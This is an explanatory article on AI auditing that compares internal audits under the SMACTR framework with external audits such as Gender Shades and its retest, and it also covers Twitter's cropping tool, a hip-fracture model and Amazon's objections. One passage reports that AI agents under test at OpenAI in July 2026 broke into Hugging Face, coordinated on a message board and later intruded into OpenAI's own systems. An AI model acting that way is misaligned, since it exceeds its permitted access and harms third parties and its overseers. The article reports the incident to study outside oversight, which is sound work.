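# Internal and external AI audits: the SMACTR framework and the debate over who should do the auditing

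## What an AI audit is and how this debate began

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the way its makers built it, against stated expectations. These may come from a law, an industry standard, the maker's own published principles or a claim in its advertising. Some companies audit their own systems and some pay a firm to do it. Journalists and academics also audit commercial products, often without asking permission.

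Researchers disagree about which of these people should do the auditing. In January 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out a procedure, called SMACTR after the initials of its stages, by which a company's own employees audit a system before its release. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, of which Google is a partner. Others hold that audits lead to more change when outsiders run them without the company's consent and publish results that name the company. Their best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial face-analysis software.

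### What counts as an audit

An audit differs from research in general because it tests a product against stated expectations. For Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, an audit compares how a product behaves with clearly articulated standards and claims, which excludes most open-ended inquiry into what the product might do to society. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, similarly separate audits, which end in a determination such as pass or fail, from impact assessments, which end in a list of risks. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, however, count the impact assessments required by European data-protection law as a kind of internal audit.

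*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, uses a much narrower definition. It reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous checks by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and uses "assessment" for the wider class. A study like *Gender Shades*, which needed only what an ordinary customer could get, would not meet that standard.

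Some of this disagreement comes from two older uses of the word "audit". A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules, with the company's cooperation. In the social sciences, an audit study is a covert test for discrimination. Researchers might send employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, then compare the replies. The employers don't agree to take part, and the test would fail if they knew about it. People who think of financial audits tend to see access to records as part of an audit, while those who think of covert tests see little need for the company's permission.

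### Who audits, and on what terms

An internal audit is an audit by a company's own employees. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The public learned about this case through press reports in 2018, which is unusual. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), companies do not typically disclose the results of their internal audits.

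An external audit is an audit by people outside the company. If the company chooses and pays them, it is also a commissioned audit. For example, HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA assessed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company.

An adversarial audit, by contrast, is done without the company's consent or payment. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that is meant to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. It found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. "Adversarial" describes the auditor's relation to the company, whereas adversarial testing means feeding a system inputs meant to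 make it fail, which a company's own staff can also do.

Some audits are required by law. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and effective from 2023, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring and promotion tools for bias before their first use and every year afterwards. A summary of the results must be public.

Laws that require audits differ on who carries them out, as Cen and Alur's table of audit laws shows. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have a yearly audit by an independent auditor. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system may in some cases assess for itself whether the system meets the rules, while in others a "notified body" does so. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate for this purpose. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give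 biometric systems such as facial recognition as a case that calls for one. A legally required audit can therefore also be an internal or a commissioned audit.

### Why the usual labels mislead

The label given to a study can cause a dispute, as it did for pymetrics, a company that also screens job candidates. Two computer scientists, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, examined its code as contractors and tested its software on deliberately biased data. The study passed peer review at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit". Many members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees had co-written it.

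Whether pymetrics used the term wrongly depends on whose definition one uses. Writers on auditing commonly sort audits into first-, second- and third-party, and they agree that a first-party audit is one a company performs on itself. They disagree about how to classify an audit by a hired firm. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini call a contractor a second party and keep "third party" for auditors with no contractual relationship to the audit target, meaning the company or product under audit. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, followed them in 2023, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of European audit law, uses the same division.

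*Outsider Oversight*, however, uses the terms as older industries do. There the second party is a customer, or someone the customer hires, who checks that a supplier has kept to its contract. A government agency that tests software for bias before buying it would be an example. The third party is an ostensibly independent body hired specifically to do the audit. The paper's example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook itself hired in 2018 to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. By this usage, pymetrics' position was defensible. Raji co-wrote both papers, which came out in the summer of 2022.

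Researchers also define "external" differently. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if the company does not. Raji and colleagues define external oversight as the work of people with no employment or contractual tie to the company, and conclude that a hired consultant may be a "third party" without being "external". Lam and colleagues go further and class outside contractors as internal unless robust safeguards protect the audit from conflicts of interest.

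| | A firm that the company hires | Journalists or academics with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini | second party | third party |
| Raji and colleagues, *Outsider Oversight* | third party, but perhaps not external | external oversight, not conventionally an audit |
| Cen and Alur | external | third party |
| Lam and colleagues | internal, or external if safeguards are strong | not conventionally an audit |

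Raji and colleagues credit journalists, non-profits and academics with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, but note that people do not conventionally consider this work auditing. Lam and colleagues accept that convention because these investigators lack formal access to the system. They add that journalists usually call their work "analyses" or "investigations".

The convention looks weak. *Outsider Oversight* refers elsewhere to "the Gender Shades audit", and Verma and colleagues list researchers and civil society groups among external auditors without comment. The strongest claims for external auditing also rest on the work of unpaid outsiders, so excluding them would settle by definition a dispute that should be settled by evidence.

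Authors use terms such as "third-party audit" differently, so it is simpler to name the arrangement. A first-party audit is an internal audit. A commissioned audit is one by a firm that the company picks and pays, and may be called second-party, third-party or external. Most of Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini's examples of third-party audits are adversarial, although they also include testing by public bodies, which need not be. Of the 152 people who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve respondents described themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party, and they could choose more than one role.

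### Black-box and inside access

Auditors also differ in how much of a system they can examine. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs, usually through an API, an interface that lets outside software communicate with the system. Cen and Alur compare this to using ChatGPT, where the user sees the question and the answer but not how the system produced the answer.

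Inside access means access to training data, unreleased models, internal documents or staff. Some access falls between inside and outside. Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial views of a model's workings, such as the intermediate reasoning steps it writes before answering.

Employees are the most likely to have inside access and uninvited outsiders the least likely, but an auditor's relationship to the company doesn't fully determine access. The contractors at pymetrics, for example, read the company's code. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), a guide to auditing under the Digital Services Act, places hired auditors between the other two groups, since they may see internal documents and data but their independence can still be in doubt, as it is with employees. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of the most capable models still had only black-box access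 in December 2025.

### From Gender Shades to SMACTR

The best-known evidence for external audits predates SMACTR, the internal framework. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, which showed that three commercial products misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In January 2019, Raji and Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, for which they retested the same companies' products to see whether naming the companies publicly had made a difference. They reported that the errors had fallen. SMACTR appeared a year later at the same conference series as *Gender Shades*.

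SMACTR was partly a response to what outsiders had already achieved. Raji and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* as showing that companies need to understand the social setting in which their products operate, and they say algorithmic auditing grew out of the methods of investigative journalists and researchers. They object that external audits tend to come after a company has released its system, when the system has already harmed people.

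Some of the same people worked on both approaches. Raji wrote the follow-up to *Gender Shades* and was then joint first author of the SMACTR paper. Gebru co-wrote both *Gender Shades* and the SMACTR paper, moving from Microsoft to Google in between. *Gender Shades*, the most famous adversarial audit, tested products from three companies, including Microsoft, so one of its two authors worked for a company it audited. Read strictly, the rule that a third-party auditor has no contract with the target would disqualify the study, though the AI Now Institute gives it as a leading example of a third-party audit.

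The overlap continued little more than a week after the SMACTR conference, when Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini, Margaret Mitchell (another SMACTR author) and two colleagues presented a new external audit. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Four of its six authors worked at Google.

They warned lawmakers, some of whom wanted to make audits like *Gender Shades* a condition for approving facial recognition, that a good score on one benchmark reveals little about how a company collected its data or what other tests it ran. They asked for a framework that would cover development from end to end, which SMACTR is meant to provide. The SMACTR paper describes internal audits as a complement to external accountability, because they produce documents that outside auditors can use.

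### Where the views part

Both kinds of audit may have their uses, but researchers disagree about how much to rely on each, starting with the question of what the auditor can see. Raji and colleagues regard the outsider's lack of access as a fundamental limit, since someone who sees only outputs cannot inspect training data or earlier versions of a model. Cen and Alur value this output-only, or black-box, evidence more highly. They argue that an output can be traced with certainty to the system that produced it, whereas other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. They concede that black-box evidence does not show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

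A second question is whether the company fixes the faults an audit finds. Internal auditors can take a problem directly to the people able to change the product or cancel it. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini grant that this puts internal auditors in a good position, but add that outsiders have little way of knowing whether the company followed the auditors' advice. An adversarial auditor has no authority over the product and must rely on publicity, competitors and regulators.

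The third question is whether the auditor is free to report. Employees answer to the company whose product they criticise. A contract may bar a hired firm from disclosing its findings, and HireVue drew criticism for putting ORCAA's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Uninvited auditors sign no such agreement, but testing a product may breach its terms of service and expose them to legal action.

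## The case for internal audits: the SMACTR framework

The argument for internal audits is mostly about timing. Outsiders usually test a product after its release, but Raji and colleagues propose a dedicated team of employees who would audit a system while engineers are still building it. These auditors could see training data and unfinished models, and could ask the engineers why they made particular choices. If the risks outweighed the benefits, the company could abandon the product before anyone had used it.

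Raji and colleagues don't think ordinary quality checks can do this job. A power station can run reliably while polluting the air around it, and an AI system can likewise pass its engineering tests while breaking the company's ethical commitments. They therefore want auditors to measure a system against the company's own published AI principles. They acknowledge that critics find such principles vague, but the industry had no agreed standards to use instead. They also want auditors to follow a set procedure, citing research on tax audits in which companies were more willing to accept the result when the auditors used a fixed and vetted method.

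### Methods from older industries

Much of that procedure comes from industries where mistakes can kill people or cost a lot of money. One tool from aerospace is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways a design could fail, work out what each failure would do, and rank the failures so they can deal with the worst first. Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had applied FMEA to the ethical risks of large commercial AI systems.

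The design history file comes from the medical device industry. US law requires device makers to document their design process, including reviews, tests and changes, so that someone else can check it later. An AI company would keep a similar file on each algorithm. The model for the auditors comes from finance, where a firm's internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to its records and staff.

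AI developers, however, change their systems faster than aircraft makers do and write much less down, so an auditor may have to reconstruct records that an aircraft engineer would have kept routinely. The older industries have also had failures. Raji and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and the 2008 financial crisis. Critics cite the crisis as evidence that oversight based only on known risks can miss the largest ones.

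### The five stages

The paper shows how an audit would run at an invented consultancy, Company X, whose five AI principles are transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

The first stage, scoping, sets the audit's purpose. The product team provides its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review, which considers who the product is likely to affect and how. They also write a social impact assessment, which lists possible harms and judges how severe they would be. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. The worst likely outcome for the photo booth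 is a customer who feels annoyed or excluded, while a mistake by the child-abuse screening tool could lead to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

During mapping, auditors list the people involved, map the development process, outline the engineering, and interview the engineers and write up what they learn. They still run no tests. The interviews matter because a choice that looks sensible to one team, such as which dataset to use, can cause problems when combined with another team's choices. Auditors also start work on the FMEA at this stage. In the photo booth, failures would mostly affect people who smile differently or not at all, such as some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling. In the child-abuse tool, false alarms would overwhelm staff and might separate families, while a missed case might leave a child injured or dead.

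In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors write a checklist of the documents that should exist and then gather them. Ideally the product team has already written the two main ones. A model card describes how the team built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset and how its makers collected it. If either is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team do so. The photo booth's model card warns that someone might misuse the smile detector by treating a smile as a sign of happiness. Its datasheet covers CelebA, the collection of about 200,000 face photographs that the detector relies on.

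The paper's summary of that datasheet reverses two figures. Raji and colleagues describe the faces in CelebA as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, citing *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), but the table in that paper gives 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The error matters even in an invented example, because the audit ends with advice to add photographs of under-represented people. A team that relied on the printed figures would add lighter-skinned faces to a dataset that already consists mostly of them. A checklist that only confirms the datasheet exists would not catch the error.

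In the testing stage, the auditors try out the system, starting with the failures that the FMEA ranked highest. They feed it inputs meant to provoke those failures and record what happens. They then chart each risk as high, middle or low, using the tests to estimate how likely a failure is and the earlier interviews and impact assessment to estimate how bad it would be. In the example, the smile detector works less well for under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk, and the booth handles face data, which raises a privacy problem. For the child-abuse tool, the auditors would feed in profiles of different people and vary details that correlate with race or social class, to see whether the model has learned a prejudice.

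In reflection, the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles. They update the FMEA and, with the engineers, write a plan for reducing the risks. They also assemble the design history file and write a summary report. Company X might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and explain how it stores the photographs. It could then approve the booth. Deciding whether to release the child-abuse tool is harder, and the company might delay or cancel the tool if the team couldn't carry out the plan for reducing its risks.

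### What the framework leaves to the company

SMACTR guides companies that have already decided to audit a system. Raji and colleagues say that choosing which systems to audit is equally important, but they don't cover it. A company could therefore follow every step when auditing its photo booth and never audit its child-abuse screening tool.

Raji and colleagues also leave open how much failure is acceptable. If a classifier works better for one group than another, the engineers will want to know how small the gap has to be before release. Safety engineers usually set a level below which they tolerate a risk. Raji and colleagues suggest that AI developers could agree on a similar level, but they propose no figure.

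The SMACTR framework does not require anyone to publish the audit documents. The auditors report mainly to people inside the company. Outsiders could make good use of the documents, but the company decides whether to share them. The auditors present their findings to the company's leaders but cannot stop them from releasing the product.

These gaps worsen a weakness that Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, which makes it hard to stay objective. They warn that an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. They also write that internal audits have helped control risk in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, where they are only one part of a wider system of required checks. SMACTR on its own lets the company choose which system to audit, which standard to apply and who reads the report.

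### A hip-fracture detector

Doctors have tried a version of the framework on a real system. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted SMACTR for medicine. It narrowed the scoping stage to the system's intended use and intended effect on patients, and gave hospitals separate tasks, since a hospital can't retrain a model but can restrict when its staff rely on it. The companion study, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), audited a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Five of the study's seven authors had built the model, so this was an internal audit, though the developers did it themselves rather than a separate team.

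For the FMEA, the team scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity, where 4 meant it could injure or kill someone, and from 1 to 4 for frequency, where 4 meant several times a day. Engineers often add a score for how easily someone would notice the failure, but the team left this out because hospital staff could not easily notice most of them. Liu and colleagues caution that such scores only rank risks against each other and can't show that a system is safe.

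The model was trained on 45,786 X-ray images from an Adelaide hospital. On 400 new images, half with fractures, it did better than five radiologists. Its AUC, a measure of how well a test separates two groups (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.994, against 0.969 for the radiologists. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints were unusually common among them. The test set held six such cases, some due to Paget's disease, and the model got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of cases overall. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily have seen.

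Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that six cases are very few, but say the purpose of the audit was to find possible dangers rather than to prove an effect statistically. The study's most serious finding came from a more conventional check, not from the audit. When the researchers tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford, the share of fractures it caught fell from 95.5% to 75% at the threshold they had set in advance. They judged that the model would be unusable there unless someone reset the threshold.

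They published the audit documents, including the full FMEA, in an appendix. However, they were academics with no funding for the study, and they offered the model to anyone who asked. Their work is evidence that the method can find faults that don't show up in average scores, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would publish such faults in its own product.

### Twitter's cropping tool

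A study by three Twitter employees is more informative on that point. It was an internal audit, but the employees followed their own research questions rather than SMACTR's stages, so neither this study nor the hip-fracture study is a full SMACTR audit published by a company.

Twitter used to crop photographs automatically to fit its previews. A model predicted which parts of a picture people would look at, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Twitter had tested the model for bias before release and found none, according to a company statement in REVOLT's *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women* (2021). In one early test, described in Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, staff placed two faces from different groups in one image and noted which face the model scored higher. They did this 200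 times for each pair of groups.

In September 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's image-cropping tool favoured people with lighter skin, and one user ran an experiment of 92 trials. Twitter then re-examined the tool, and Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, found systematic differences between groups. Dave (2021), in *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people, men*, reported for Reuters that the tool departed from equal selection by 8% in favour of women and by 4% in favour of white people.

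Yee and colleagues also traced part of the cause to the software's use of only the single highest-scoring point, which meant a small difference in scores could determine the whole crop. They recommended removing this kind of cropping altogether, partly because no fairness score could capture the harm of a crop that showed a woman's body instead of her face. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethical AI team, publicly agreed that how to crop a picture was "a decision best made by people".

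This case counts both for and against internal audits. Twitter's staff tested the model before release, an opportunity that Raji and colleagues see as the main advantage of insiders, but still missed a bias that ordinary users noticed. Once the staff looked properly, they explained the problem, published it and recommended a design change. They had concentrated on race and gender, and a few months later Collier (2021), in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find*, reported evidence from other researchers that the tool also tended to ignore people with white or grey hair, headscarves or wheelchairs. The varied review panel that SMACTR calls for is meant to prevent such oversights.

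In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed Chowdhury's whole team in a mass layoff, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter’s AI and ML layoffs matter*. One former member, quoted in Analytics Insight's *Musk Wanted Transparency in Twitter Yet Fired the Team Behind It*, said it was everyone "minus one". Chowdhury said that before the takeover the company had put the team's work on hold and told its members "not to rock the boat". The dismissals show how easily a company can end its own internal auditing, but they aren't good evidence that Twitter was punishing the team for its findings, since it laid off so many other people at the same time.

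### Do only insiders have access?

Raji and colleagues themselves say that outsiders lack access because companies often treat models and data as trade secrets. But a company can choose to share its secrets, or the law can require it to. Outsiders inspect confidential records in other industries, and the medical-device rules that SMACTR borrows from exist partly to allow such inspections.

Casper and colleagues developed this reply in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They agreed with Raji and colleagues that testing outputs is not enough, but concluded that companies should give outside auditors more access. An auditor who can examine a model's internal workings can mount stronger attacks on it and retrain it to find out what it can do. The company's own test results and documents about the model's training help the auditor decide what to test. Casper and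 colleagues also described technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let a company grant this access without losing control of its systems.

Liu and colleagues disagree with part of this. They think an auditor who can run new cases through a medical model gets most of the benefit of having the model itself, and that seeing the full training data is a low priority if the developer supplies a good datasheet. The hip-fracture study fits their view, because the radiologist needed only the X-rays, the correct diagnoses and the model's outputs to find the problem with abnormal bones. This case is favourable, though, because the model performs one narrow task and doctors can establish the right answer. Outputs alone are less helpful when auditors want to know why a general-purpose system did something unexpected.

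OpenAI faced that problem in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board the agents had used to coordinate, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

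This is far more than an API offers, but less than an employee might have. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to ask for data because they couldn't search the company's systems. At first OpenAI planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided a much fuller set. To check that set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

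The agreement with OpenAI also limited what they could investigate. It covered seven questions about the agents and the attack, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which excluded the agents' use of similar message boards since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

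Outsiders can evidently get inside access if a company agrees to it. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, but a commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, said OpenAI's terms were extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes, and suggested a law requiring this after serious incidents. However, crash investigators arrive after the damage, as METR did. To match what SMACTR offers, outsiders would also need access before release, as the US regulator has when it reviews high-risk medical devices.

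## The case for external audits: Gender Shades and its follow-up

The SMACTR paper's criticism that external auditors arrive late and see little of the systems they audit applies to Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades*. Yet within seven months of receiving the results, all three audited companies had released new versions of their systems that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The case for external audits depends heavily on whether the audit caused those improvements.

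### How the test worked

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Each could label a photographed face as male or female, among other things. The companies didn't document how accurate the labels were on standard tests or what training data they had used.

The usual collections of test photographs could easily hide failures on darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru checked two and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries' populations are at opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

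A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because people of the same race can have very different skin. They counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They also divided the faces by sex, which gave four subgroups. The smallest, darker-skinned women, made up 21.3% of the set.

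In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through each company's API. Raji and Buolamwini later called this a "carrier puppet" audit, because the auditor plays the part of a developer whose app would carry the API's errors to its users. With a finished app, an outsider often can't tell whether a fault comes from the model or from something built around it. Testing the API directly also avoids this problem.

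Overall, the products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of faces correctly. But they misclassified 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM) of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% (MIT News, *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*), close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

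Picture quality might have explained some of this, since most of the lighter-skinned faces came from European parliaments, which tended to post sharper portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison among South Africa's 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members, whose portraits were consistent. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women, a gap that picture quality could not explain. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data held too few faces with similar features or styles of dress and hair, but could not check.

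### Private notice, then publication

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the *New York Times* described the study in *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy* (Lohr, 2018). Buolamwini and Gebru presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February.

Raji and Buolamwini call this procedure coordinated bias disclosure and compare it to how security researchers handle software flaws. Security researchers tell the software's maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish even if the maker has already fixed it. The private period gives companies a chance to respond, and the prospect of publication discourages them from ignoring the problem.

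Gender Shades named three rivals at once to add pressure. Some earlier audits had kept the companies anonymous, so no company had a reputation to defend. Others had tested only one product. Raji and Buolamwini argue that when several competitors appear in the same study, each has reason to worry that another will fix its product first. Naming several well-known companies also attracts more journalists.

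### The retest

Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the three APIs again on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that *Gender Shades* had not covered. The error gap is the difference in error between a product's worst-served and best-served subgroups.

| | Error gap, May 2017 (points) | Error gap, August 2018 (points) | Days until new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 66 |
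| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 189 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | – |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 | – |

Raji and Buolamwini don't say what date they count the days from, but it was almost certainly the date of the private notice. Corbett and Vanian (2018), in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*, date Microsoft's announcement to 26 June 2018, exactly 189 days after 19 December. (Buolamwini and Gebru's project website dates the notice to 22 December, which doesn't fit the count.) Counting from the same date, IBM released its new version on 23 February, two weeks after the newspaper report.

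Raji and Buolamwini report that error on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7% to 30.4%, but these figures are differences in percentage points and are easy to misread as relative reductions. IBM's error on this subgroup fell from 34.7% to 16.97%, a drop of 17.73 points, or about half its original error. Overall error also fell at all three companies, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they had not narrowed the gap by serving other people worse.

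The comparison is valid only if both studies measured the same thing, and the 2018 paper leaves some doubt. It defines error through "positive predictive value", which normally means how often a given label is right. By that definition, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women in the South African images should have been zero, because the product never labelled a man as female. The reported 23.8% makes sense only as the share of those women that the product misclassified, which is also what the retest measured.

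### Did the audit cause the improvements?

In August 2018, Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, about as many as the three named companies' products had a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini take this as a sign that the audit had prompted the companies it named to improve their products. But nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so they might have been much worse then and improved just as quickly.

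Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the two companies were not a random sample. Kairos knew about the problem, yet its product still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps reading about an audit motivates a company less than appearing in one, but Kairos was also small and may have needed more time. A commentary published with the paper's 2023 revision accepts that the study does not prove the audit caused the changes.

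The pattern of improvement also fits more than one explanation. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women and least for lighter-skinned men, as one would expect if the companies were responding to the audit. But the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have helped everyone else more. Developers also had another reason to work on this kind of software, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was starting a new challenge in 2017 to improve it.

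The companies' own statements are more helpful, and they differ. IBM told Buolamwini it had been working on its new version for nine months, so it started well before the private notice. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", though IBM had used the model to address her questions and her benchmark. The audit can't have been why IBM began the new version, but it may have changed how IBM tested and presented it.

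The best evidence that the audit influenced a product is Microsoft's announcement of its update in June 2018. Microsoft had also said at first that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. But in the announcement, it said the changes addressed "recent concerns" that such products worked best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women, and it linked to the *Gender Shades* project. Its staff had expanded the training and test photographs, collected new data with skin tone, sex and age in mind, and improved the classifier.

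Face++ had not replied to Buolamwini by 6 February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at statements in English, so they may have missed an explanation in Chinese. Face++ released its new version a day after Microsoft released its own, which is too soon for Face++ to have built it in response.

The audit probably sped up Microsoft's improvements and may have influenced IBM's, while its effect on Face++ is unknown. Twitter's response to public complaints about its cropping tool is some further evidence that publicity can get companies to change. But neither case had a proper comparison group, and both involved faults that a company could fix without giving up an important product.

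### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the retest, which included its Rekognition product, as soon as Raji and Buolamwini's paper came out in January 2019. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, set out the objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood mainly argued that the researchers had tested the wrong function. Facial analysis describes a face, for example as male or smiling, whereas facial recognition tries to match it to other pictures of the same person. Police mostly want facial recognition. Wood said Amazon used different technology and data for each, so errors in one could not be used to judge the accuracy of the other.

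Buolamwini answered that any software that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a person's apparent sex to narrow a search (Biometric Update, *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*). Other researchers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defended her in a letter, writing that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other" (Insurance Journal, *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath*, 2019). At least 25 researchers, some of them from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, signed the letter and called on Amazon to stop selling the technology to police (Metz and Singer, *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*).

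Wood was right that nobody can work out the rate of false matches from errors in labelling sex. The paper was open to this objection because it described its targets as "facial recognition products". But Amazon also sold the function that Raji and Buolamwini tested, and an error rate of 31% on darker-skinned women is a serious fault in it, whichever function the police use.

Amazon also complained that the audit had tested an outdated version, saying it had made significant improvements in November 2018. This is a limit of external audits, which test a product on one day and may be published months later. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one.

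A third dispute was about confidence scores. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and Wood said the results couldn't be interpreted without knowing the minimum score the researchers had required. That minimum can greatly affect the measured error rate. In its own version of the *Gender Shades* test, IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate of 16.97%.

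A strict threshold, however, can hide the problem that the audit was meant to find. When Buolamwini and Gebru plotted the confidence scores of IBM's 2017 product, lighter-skinned people scored close to 1, while darker-skinned women ranged from about 0.75 to 1. Ignoring uncertain answers would therefore have excluded many more darker-skinned women, the group on whom the product did worst. Customers may not apply a threshold anyway. Amazon recommended 99% for police using facial recognition, but a spokesperson for the Washington County Sheriff's Office, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." The office later added that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions.

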